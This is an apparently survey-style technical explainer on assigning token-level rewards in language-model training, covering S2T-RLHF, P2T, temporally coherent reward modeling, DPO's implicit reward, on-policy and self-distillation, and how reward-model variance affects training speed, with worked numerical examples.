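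Chen and colleagues trained a Gemma-2-9B policy with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%. The corresponding figures were about 52% and 38% against ABC, and 48% and 43% against SCAR. With a larger reward model as the judge, the lead over SCAR shrank to less than two points.

The evidence that S2T-RLHF is more stable is weaker. During the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.001 between measurements with S2T-RLHF and 0.011 with ordinary PPO, but the standard deviations, 0.013 and 0.034, are larger than the averages. Stress tests with higher learning rates support the researchers' argument more directly, because splitting the score by tokens alone was more prone to early instability than splitting it by sentences.

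For math, a process reward model already provides a score for each step, but a step can contain hundreds of tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide the step score further with a method called P2T. It measures a token's influence by how much the step score would change if an uninformative token replaced it. Testing every replacement would take one run of the reward model per token, so P2T estimates them all at once:

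influence of a token ≈ gradient × (token's embedding − replacement's embedding)

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The gradient shows how fast the step score changes when those numbers change slightly. The estimate assumes the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the replacement, which may not hold for such a large change.

P2T then takes the absolute value of each token's influence and calculates the token's share w of the step's total. The token's reward is the step score × (1 + 0.5w). In a step that scores −0.8, a token with 40% of the influence gets −0.96, and a token with 1% gets −0.804. Every token receives the full step score before this adjustment, so P2T doesn't strictly divide the score among tokens. It adds each token's reward to GRPO's usual advantage, which comes from checking the final answer.

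With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO alone averaged 48.0% on seven sets of math problems. Giving every token the full score of its step raised this to 50.6%, and P2T reached 53.8%. P2T beat GRPO on every model and problem set that Wu and colleagues tried. With a smaller model, it reached GRPO's best accuracy in a third to a quarter of the training steps.

The additional gain of 3.2 points is surprising because P2T changes the rewards so little. In a 50-token step, it raises the size of the average token's reward by only 1%. Changing the strength of the adjustment also made little difference. Accuracy was 53.5% at half the usual strength and 53.2% at twice the usual strength. If the gain comes from finding the influential tokens, one would expect strength to matter more, so independent repetitions would be valuable.

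The choice of replacement token mattered more. A padding token gave 53.8%, while an end-of-turn token gave 50.3%, slightly less than the undivided step score. Wu and colleagues suggest that an end-of-turn token carries information about whether the answer is complete, so inserting one does more than remove a word. SCAR's blanks could cause a similar problem. A version of P2T that used the signs, and so could treat some tokens in a step as helpful and others as harmful, reached only 52.6%.

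### Training useful readings

RED depends most directly on readings from unfinished answers, which Nikulkov found to be close to chance in ordinary reward models. The remedy, published by Meta in April 2026, is temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM). It keeps the usual preference data and model design, and adds two terms to the training loss:

- Lookahead: the squared difference between each reading and the final score, summed over the answer.
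- Smoothness: the squared difference between each reading and the next one, summed over the answer.

The lookahead term teaches the model to predict the average final score. Suppose that one in six training answers with the false claim about Canberra later corrects it and scores 0.7, while the others score 0.1. The average final score is then 0.2, and a reading of 0.2 gives the lowest average squared error, 0.05. A reading of 0.1 gives 0.06, and a reading of 0.4 gives 0.09.

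The same is true in general. Let Z be the final score, m its average over the ways the text might continue, and f the reading. Then

average of (Z − f)² = average of (Z − m)² + (m − f)²

Squaring Z − f also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because Z's deviations above and below m cancel out. Changing the reading f affects only (m − f)², which is smallest when f equals m. The lookahead term therefore favours a reading equal to the expected final score.

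Under the smoothness term, the last reading before the final score has that score as its target, so its best value is the expected final score. The reading one token earlier has this expectation as its target, and the average of the possible expectations is again the expected final score. The same reasoning applies to every earlier token.

Both terms treat the later number as fixed, so training moves only the earlier reading. If training could move all the readings together, the smoothness term would pull each one to halfway between the previous reading and the expected next one. With 0.8 before the false claim and 0.2 expected after the following token, the reading at the claim would be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and part of the drop would wrongly fall on the following token instead of the claim.

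Lookahead and smoothness are also the two standard ways to train a value function in reinforcement learning. Lookahead compares each prediction with the final return, and smoothness compares it with the learner's own next prediction. The only difference is that the target here comes from the reward model itself.

Nikulkov trained both kinds of reward model on the same public preference dataset and tested them on pairs that neither had seen:

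| Base model | Half answers, ordinary | Half answers, TCRM | Full answers, ordinary | Full answers, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
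| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

TCRM improved accuracy on half answers for every model and barely changed accuracy on full answers. The improvement was much smaller for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Implicit rewards, which are calculated from a language model's probabilities, reached 75.3% accuracy with that model but were less accurate on full answers.

With Llama 3.1 8B, lookahead alone reached 77.9% on half answers and smoothness alone 61.1%, so lookahead probably accounts for most of the improvement. Both terms need small weights. At 100 times its usual weight, lookahead reduced accuracy on complete answers to 72.8%. Nikulkov writes that fixing the target helps protect this accuracy, but in the published results for lookahead, accuracy is slightly higher without a fixed target at nearly every weight.

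The readings were also less accurate on other datasets. A TCRM model that scored 84.6% on half answers from its own dataset scored 71.1% on a second dataset and 58.0% on a third. An ordinary model trained on the same data scored 50.7% on the second and 50.0% on the third, so some of the improvement carried over. Accuracy on complete answers fell by similar amounts.

Even on familiar data, the readings only approximate the expected final score. When a reading was high, the final score tended to be higher still, whereas an exact reading would be too low as often as too high. The model therefore adjusted its readings too little in response to the information it already had.

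### TCRM as a critic and an error finder

Since TCRM's readings approximate expected scores, one model can serve as both reward model and critic in PPO. Nikulkov tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in two versions that save memory, one with the TCRM model frozen and one with a small trainable adapter for the critic:

| Set-up | Peak memory per GPU | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
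| TCRM, frozen | 54.8 GB | 54.1 s |
| TCRM, with adapter | 54.9 GB | 67.7 s |

Both versions cut peak memory by 27%, but only the frozen one made steps faster, by 19%. The comparison of answer quality used the version with an adapter. On 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro preferred the TCRM policy's answer in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 34.3%, a difference easily explained by chance. In the rest, it called a tie or its verdict changed with the order of the answers. For the frozen version, Nikulkov reports similar scores from a separate reward model.

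TCRM was accurate from the start, whereas an ordinary critic took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, but this did not lead to measurably better answers. The experiment set λ to 1, where the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out of the advantage estimate. Better predictions could then reduce noise, but the policy still learned from a single score at the end. The result shows that TCRM can save memory, but it does not show that rewards for each token improve a policy.

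Nikulkov also tested whether the readings could locate mistakes in math solutions, using ProcessBench. This is the test on which the Qwen team's reward model scored 56.5 after training on human step labels. The TCRM model had 8 billion parameters and learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right:

| Reward model | Training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM, 8B | General preferences | 23.7 |
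| TCRM, 8B | Final answers in math | 44.9 |
| Implicit rewards, 8B | Final answers in math | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Math steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Math steps | 78.3 |

Much of TCRM's score came from the math data. Model size does not explain the gap to the best result, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored almost as high as the 72-billion-parameter one. Step labels are still far more useful for finding errors than scores learned from final answers.

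The test also compares two ways to divide a score. When Nikulkov applied ABC to the math-trained TCRM model, the model's attention weights scored 24.7, compared with 44.9 for its readings. In this case, attention was a much poorer guide to where a solution went wrong.

### Why RED can work with unreliable readings

If ordinary reward models' readings are close to chance halfway through an answer, RED's token rewards may be mostly noise. The size of the changes between tokens also suggests this, because RED would pass each change to the policy as a reward. In Nikulkov's ordinary Llama reward model, the reading typically moved by about 3 points from one token to the next, almost as much as its typical distance from the final score, 3.7 points. With TCRM, the typical change was about 0.24 points.

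RED can still help because the jumps cancel in the total. It might spread the score in a way that suits PPO even when the individual rewards are poor, as the tests with added noise suggest. The reward models in Li and colleagues' experiments may also have given better readings than the ones Nikulkov tested. But a rise in the final reward does not by itself show that RED identified the important words. Nikulkov leaves training with TCRM's token rewards to future work, so it is not known how much the policy would improve with better readings.

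The other methods score different kinds of text. ABC scores only the finished answer, so it avoids partial answers but assumes that attention shows which tokens matter. S2T-RLHF deletes one word at a time from a complete answer, which keeps the text fairly close to the reward model's training data. P2T uses the score at the end of a step, where a process reward model has been trained to give one. SCAR scores answers with blanks, which are further from normal text, and Nikulkov's results are a reason to test those scores before relying on them.

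Training the reward model to score sentences can also make its intermediate readings meaningful. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a sentence's reward as the reading at its end minus the reading at its start. The reward model learns from ordinary preferences between whole answers. If every sentence had the same weight, the intermediate readings would cancel and training would again not constrain their values. The model therefore learns a different weight for each sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version beat an ordinary reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of choosing between complete answers.

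### A wrong total stays wrong

Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to a confident, detailed answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital, and 0.6 to one that names Canberra. Any way of splitting these scores among tokens that preserves the totals leaves the wrong answer 0.3 ahead. A split that accurately reflects the reward model's judgment could give much of the 0.9 to the word "Sydney", and the policy would then learn the mistake sooner.

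Chan and colleagues recognize this risk. In their experiments, ABC did not lead to more overoptimization than ordinary PPO, but they did not study the question fully. Li and colleagues' results for LLaMA3-8B show that a higher score can fail to produce better answers. On questions, RED raised the average reward from 3.97 to 5.63, but the trained policy's margin, as judged by GPT-4, rose only from 12.5 to 13.0 points. Chen and colleagues list reward model errors among the problems that S2T-RLHF cannot fix.

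P2T similarly depends on the reward model that supplies its scores. With three different process reward models, it reached 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0%. The lowest result is below the 50.6% that the best process reward model achieved without P2T, so choosing a better reward model mattered at least as much as distributing its scores.

Token credits can still help developers find a fault in the reward model. When asked for the capital of Italy, a TCRM model gave its highest score to the single word "Rome". Adding the true detail that the city is also known as the Eternal City lowered the score, and the token-level readings showed that the drop began with the extra words. If people would welcome that detail, the reward model is wrong to penalize it. Correcting the mistake requires new preference data or another source of judgment, because dividing the existing score differently among the tokens would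 not remove the error.

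## Token signals from language-model probabilities

Engineers can compare the probabilities that two language models assign to each token in the same text. This gives a number for every token without anyone having to label parts of an answer or split its score among the tokens. The usual comparison is the log-ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

Suppose a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model assigns a probability to each token in it. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the log-ratio is ln(0.6 / 0.2) = +1.10. If the teacher gives another token 0.01 and the student gave it 0.5, the log-ratio is ln(0.01 / 0.5) = −3.91. Used as rewards, these values make the first token more likely in future and the second much less likely.

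Several training methods use this number and differ mainly in which two models they compare:

| Method | Probability on top | Probability below |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | Policy trained on preferences | Reference policy |
| On-policy distillation | Teacher | Student |
| Self-distillation | Model with the solution in its prompt | Same model without the solution |
| Direct-OPD | Small model after reinforcement learning | Same small model before it |

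### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, π* = π_ref × exp(r / β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

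Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( β × log(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β × log(π*(B) / π_ref(B)) )

DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and minimizes the same loss used to train an ordinary reward model. The policy's implicit reward is β × log(π / π_ref). Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer three times as likely as it was under the reference and the rejected answer half as likely. The implicit rewards are then +0.11 and −0.07, so the model predicts a 54% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. If people choose it more often than that, training widens the gap between the two implicit rewards.

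The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out circular preferences. It also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for its reward. Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, but that reward may not match people's preferences on answers outside the dataset. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the answers as the reference. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data.

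The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward also splits into one number per token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that, for the optimal policy,

β × log(π*(y | s) / π_ref(y | s)) = r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where V* is the value under that policy, with the KL penalty included. This is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. Preference data leave the division of the total among the tokens open, and the log-ratio picks one division because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1.

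The credit for a token therefore depends on the reference model, much as an advantage depends on the policy. Suppose "Canberra" has a reward of 1, "Sydney" has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. If the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, the implicit rewards are +0.28 for "Canberra" and −0.72 for "Sydney". If it gives "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1%, they are +0.004 and −0.996. The preferences fix the difference between the two rewards, which is 1 in both cases.

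The evidence that DPO finds the right tokens in practice is thin. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k, and changed the entry-level job to a management position. In a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters, the implicit rewards changed mainly at these two errors. They present this as a qualitative result and call for a larger study.

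The sign of an implicit reward can also be confusing. The log-ratio is never positive when averaged over the reference model's own answers. If engineers fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers, as is common, the average implicit reward of those answers must fall during DPO, even as their margin over the rejected answers grows.

### How implicit rewards compare with ordinary ones

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit and ordinary reward models generalize differently even when they start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. The researchers trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four wordings of each. Both kinds were perfect on those wordings. On paraphrases, the ordinary models still ranked every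 pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of them correctly, far worse than guessing.

An ordinary reward model scores its internal representation of the whole answer, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward model has to raise the probabilities of particular tokens, which can lower the probabilities of synonyms that would fit in the same place.

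In a larger test with six language models, ordinary reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased and translated answers. Implicit reward models did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to math or code. Razin and colleagues also rejected a popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit model must learn to generate good answers before it can identify them. Their implicit models identified routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start with 99.3% accuracy, but generated no correct routes themselves.

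Implicit rewards are attractive for math because they can score each step without step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, collected eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems and checked only the final answers. They trained a language model so that its log-ratio for a whole solution predicted whether the answer was right. Some versions used DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and others used a cross-entropy loss on single solutions. Each step's reward is then the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

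Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to any point equals

β × log( average of exp(r / β) )

with the average taken over the ways the reference model might continue. This is not the ordinary expected score. If half the continuations score 1 and half score 0, the expected score is 0.5, but with β at 0.05, as in the experiments, the formula gives 0.97. A small β thus makes a step look almost as good as its best continuation.

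The researchers used the rewards to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three language models, judging each solution by its worst step:

| Scorer | Right answers, average |
|---|---|
| No choice, one solution per problem | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, without reward training | 45.8% |
| Best of three public ordinary reward models | 46.9% |
| Process reward model trained on sampled continuations | 47.8% |
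| Implicit rewards, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Best public process reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit rewards, DPO | 50.4% |

On the same data, labelling steps from sampled continuations took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. The lead over ordinary reward models is less certain, because those models were trained on different problems and solutions. An untrained model's probabilities came within 5 points of the best result, so much of the benefit did not require learning a reward.

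The DPO-trained model was the best scorer, but its accuracy when solving problems itself fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8%. In theory, the optimal scorer is also the optimal policy, but training compares only the solutions in the dataset, and the policy can shift probability to text that appears in none of them.

### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a student learns to imitate texts that a teacher has written. It gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which then lead it into text unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation uses the student's answers instead:

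1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer once and computes the probability of each token, given the text before it.
3. Each token's reward is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. The update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The student writes the first token 20% of the time and gets a reward of +1.10. It writes the second 80% of the time and gets −0.69. The average reward is −0.33, which is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. On-policy distillation is therefore like keeping only the KL penalty from RLHF, with the teacher as the reference policy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extremely Sparse Supervision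 Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* that the best possible result is a copy of the teacher.

The method has its greatest advantage on problems that the student rarely solves. If the student succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain a success. The other 92% of groups give GRPO no training signal. The teacher still gives a signal for every token of a failed answer, including the first wrong one.

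The savings in computation can be large. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024, a US math competition, after 1,800 hours of GPU time instead of 17,920. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cites a similar result from the Qwen team, reached with about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning needed. Part of the savings comes from using a teacher that its developers have already trained. A team that had to train the teacher first would need to include that computation in the total.

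With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the teacher computes 1.5 billion probabilities for a 10,000-token answer. Sending them all to the student's training process uses a lot of bandwidth, so most systems send only the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a sparse scoring procedure added to the training software Miles to reduce this data transfer. When only these probabilities are sent, the reward at each position depends on a single sampled token, so it is noisier than a comparison of all the probabilities.

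A few tokens can also dominate an update. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −13.1. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) saw the size of the updates spike sharply after about 15 steps. Subtracting the batch's average reward from each reward and dividing by the batch's standard deviation removed the spikes and raised average scores by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Training may be harder to stabilize on long tasks, where a study summarized in jianyuh's *On Policy Distillation* (2026) found the single-token version brittle.

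According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a higher-scoring model is a good teacher only if its way of reasoning is compatible with the student's and it has abilities that the student's earlier training did not already cover.

### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation needs no stronger model because the same model can be both student and teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the student only the problem, while the teacher also sees a reference solution and rates each token the student wrote. For example, the problem might ask for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. If the model gives the final "14" a probability of 0.2 without the solution and 0.9 with it, the log-ratio is +1.50. The extra information could also be feedback, such as the error message from a failed test, which the teacher sees before rating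 the student's program.

Bayes' rule gives a simple interpretation of this signal. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, then

log P(token | solution) − log P(token) = log P(solution | text with token) − log P(solution | text before token)

A token would thus get credit for making the reference solution more likely, so a valid solution that uses a different method could lose credit. Zhao, Xie and colleagues prompt the teacher to solve the problem in its own way after studying the reference, which may reduce this risk.

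With Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation beat GRPO on all the math tests after the same number of updates. It used answers of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO's could be up to 16,000. Within 100 updates, more than half of GRPO's batches had no differences in reward. However, some of the strongest signals in self-distillation concerned style rather than mathematics. The method had to cap how much each possible token could contribute to keep stylistic words from dominating training.

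### How many tokens matter

Several studies from 2026 found that training on every token is often unnecessary and sometimes harmful. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained on only one or two tokens per answer, about 0.05% of the total. Across nine teacher-student pairs, training on the tokens with the most extreme log-ratios usually matched or beat training on all tokens. Even training on one token chosen at random improved the student.

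The random result suggests that the signals are highly redundant. The ignored tokens may still be useful, because an update based on one token changes parameters that affect all the others. Copying the teacher cannot be the whole explanation either, because in one pairing an 8-billion-parameter student trained on the single most positive token per answer outperformed its 4-billion-parameter teacher, and some of the most successful versions moved the student further from the teacher overall.

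Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-OPD*, found that leaving out tokens at random helped a small student more than a student as large as its teacher. A 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 30.2% on a set of math problems when it learned from every token, and 38.4% when it learned from a random 80% of them. The student as large as its teacher scored 71.2% with every token and 72.6% with a random 30%.

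Choosing the tokens with the largest log-ratios worked less well than one might expect, because the log-ratio ignores how likely a token is in absolute terms. The log-ratio is 2.30 if the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, but also if they give it 0.0001 and 0.001, although the teacher almost never generates a token with a probability that low. When the researchers kept the 10% of tokens with the largest log-ratios, tokens to which both models gave very low probabilities made up 21% of the selection but half of the total reward. Replacing these tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

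DIAL-OPD therefore ranks tokens by a mixture of the log-ratio and the plain difference between the probabilities. With equal weight on each, the two tokens above score 1.29 and 0.05. Training on only the top 40% of tokens raised the average score across seven math tests by up to 5.25 points compared with training on all of them.

The same problem affects Direct-OPD, which trains a large student using the log-ratio of a small model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning. In *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that this log-ratio can stay the same while the change in the small model's behaviour shrinks to zero. They trained the student on only the 10% of positions where the small model's probabilities had changed most. Compared with training on all positions, this improved accuracy in seven of eight settings and matched it in the eighth,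 with an average gain of 0.95 points. Training only on the positions that had changed least made the student worse than before training.

A large log-ratio can also mislead when both models give sensible probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues stress that the reward measures the teacher's preference for a token, not the token's contribution to a correct answer. If the student writes "So" where the teacher would nearly always write "Therefore", the penalty can be −3.91, as large as the penalty for a false claim. If the student has already written that 17 × 6 is 112, a teacher that continues from the mistake may favour 121 as the result of adding 9, so 121 would get a positive reward for being consistent with the error.

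### Where the teacher's behaviour came from

None of these methods runs a separate reward model while the student trains, but DPO still depends on a reward that is implicit in the policy. That reward comes from preference pairs, so mistakes in those pairs or gaps between them affect the result.

In distillation, the student's reward comes from the teacher, so its quality depends on how the teacher was trained. In Direct-OPD, the reward signal is the change that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards made in the small model. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, build a teacher in a similar way. They collect answers to about 1,000 math problems and train a copy of the policy on their outcomes for many more updates than usual. The copy drifts far from the original, so they use its log-ratios to train the original policy with limits on how far it can move.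 The resulting policy performs as well as the copy or better and stays much closer to the starting point. The token rewards all derive from one score per answer.

If the teacher learned from a faulty reward model, the student can inherit the fault. The reward model in the earlier example scores the Sydney answer 0.3 higher than the Canberra one. If the reference policy picks each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the optimal teacher picks Sydney 95% of the time. A student that still picks each half the time gets a signal of +0.64 for "Sydney" and −2.36 for "Canberra", although its own training uses no reward model.

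Distillation limits some of the damage because a reward that compares the teacher with the current student shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, which gives training a natural end point. A policy trained against a reward model, by contrast, can keep finding higher scores. Direct-OPD and the method of Chen, Wang and Yan lose part of this protection because they divide by a fixed model's probabilities, so the reward does not shrink as the student changes. Chen, Wang and Yan found that this made it easier for the student to surpass the teacher, but it also moved the student further from its starting point. Their method still limits each update, and Direct-OPD keeps a KL penalty.

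In math, a teacher can get its advantage from checked answers or a reference solution, without a learned reward model. It is much less clear where a teacher for people's preferences would come from. A chatbot whose answers people like usually became that way through preference data, and the strongest chatbot has no stronger one to learn from. Self-distillation would require adding useful information to the teacher's prompt. A request for advice or a joke has no reference solution to add, but a person's criticism of the answer or a written description of what people want might work. Someone would still have to supply the criticism or description, and the model would have to interpret it correctly.

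The distillation experiments described here provide little evidence about that case, because they mostly concern math and other reasoning tasks. Hao and colleagues list open-ended writing and long conversations among the uses they have yet to explore. LMSYS does show that distillation can transfer a habit as well as a skill. A student trained with no reward for solving the task learned its teacher's shorter style of reasoning and kept its own level of performance. The same process could transfer a tone that people like or one that only scored well with a reward model, and the log-ratio would not distinguish between them.

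## What makes a reward model weak

A better division of a score among tokens cannot correct a wrong score, and a student model can inherit a faulty reward from its teacher. The quality of the reward model therefore matters a great deal, but a reward model can be weak in at least four ways:

- It puts answers in the wrong order.
- It gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write.
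- It ranks the answers in a benchmark correctly, but not the answers of the policy in training.
- It fails on unusual answers that the policy will only start to write later in training.

A reward model can have one of these weaknesses without the others. For example, the process reward model that gave high scores to "Happy Birthday" as a solution to a math problem was useful on ordinary solutions, but it failed on a kind of answer that no policy writes at the start of training.

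### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. It depends on which model wrote the answers. On-policy accuracy is measured on pairs sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy accuracy is measured on answers from other models, which most benchmarks use.

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that a policy is likely to write to a prompt. For two answers y and y′ that the policy writes independently,

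reward variance = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends only on how far apart they are. Reward variance is also different from the noise in training updates, which learning methods try to reduce.

Suppose two reward models score answers to a question about Australia's capital. The numbers are invented:

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Model A | Model B |
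|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, with a short explanation | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Canberra | 40% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Sydney | 30% | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Random characters | almost 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both models rank all four answers correctly and use the full range from 0 to 1. But model B uses nearly all of that range to separate everything else from random characters, which this policy almost never writes. The reward variance is 0.096 with model A and 0.00024 with model B, which is 400 times lower.

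The comparison would be different for a much worse policy. If half of its answers were random characters, the reward variance would be 0.14 with model A and 0.24 with model B. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

The two models are equally good for best-of-n sampling because they would pick the same answer from any set. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, but show that it can make reinforcement learning very slow.

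### Why low variance slows training

When a reward model gives two answers nearly the same score, the objective is nearly flat, so each update changes the policy very little. If a policy chooses between only two answers, picks the better one with probability p, and their scores differ by d, the expected score rises at a rate of p(1 − p)d as training raises the log-odds of the better answer. With p at 0.5, the rate is 0.1 if the scores are 0.4 apart and 0.005 if they are 0.02 apart.

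Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time until the average reward has risen by a given amount is at least on the order of

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start of training. A thousandfold cut in variance raises this minimum tenfold, and the 400-fold difference between models A and B raises it 7.4 times. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

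Earlier work had shown that the gradient, which determines the size of an update, shrinks with the reward variance. Training could still be fast if the gradient grew quickly after the first few updates, but the new proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient also changes slowly. The proof gives only a minimum training time, so training can take much longer, and a high variance does not guarantee fast progress. The proof also assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, while real training estimates its updates from sampled answers.

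When a simplified policy adjusts the probability of each answer separately, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. A reward model that misorders almost every pair of answers can raise it quickly if it gives a very high score to one excellent answer and near-zero scores to the rest. The policy learns the excellent answer, and the order of the others hardly matters. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models raise the true reward quickly and others slowly, so this example doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

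Multiplying model B's scores by 20 would raise their variance 400-fold, to the same level as model A's, but it would also multiply the noise in the updates. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling up the scores did not change their results. Scaling would also multiply the reward model's mistakes. An error of 0.03 in one score would not change model A's ranking, but it could put Sydney ahead of Canberra in model B's.

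### The experiments with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, to represent the true reward and to label all the preference pairs.

The researchers first trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts. For some prompts, the policy wrote both answers, and for the rest, the answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. The share of pairs written by the policy (on-policy pairs) ranged from 0% to 100% across the five reward models.

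A sixth reward model was made artificially by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 for half of the prompts. This kept every pair of responses in the right order but made the score differences on those prompts almost too small for the policy to learn from.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
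| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

To make the variances comparable, the researchers divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total score variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, and the policy learns nothing from it because training compares answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, differences between prompts made up about three quarters of the total.

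Each reward model then trained the policy with RLOO on about 8,300 other prompts. The next table gives the correlation between each property and the gain in reward after one pass through the prompts:

| Property of the reward model | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 |
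| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.676 | 0.940 |

Variance predicted the proxy reward almost perfectly. The best predictor of the true reward was the average of variance and accuracy, which makes sense because a fast rise in the proxy reward helps only if the proxy agrees with the true reward. The artificial model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, even training on ArmoRM's own scores improved the policy more slowly than training on one of the proxies, although a proxy's advantage can disappear or reverse in longer training.

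The correlations come from only six reward models, including the artificial one, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. Among the five ordinary models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together with a correlation of 0.999, so it is impossible to tell from these five which of the two matters. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy is therefore weak evidence about reward models that people would normally train. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models.

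The artificial model is better evidence because it shows that a reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be weak. But its weakness may depend on the algorithm, since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would largely undo a multiplication by 0.001. The GRPO experiments used public reward models, not the artificial one.

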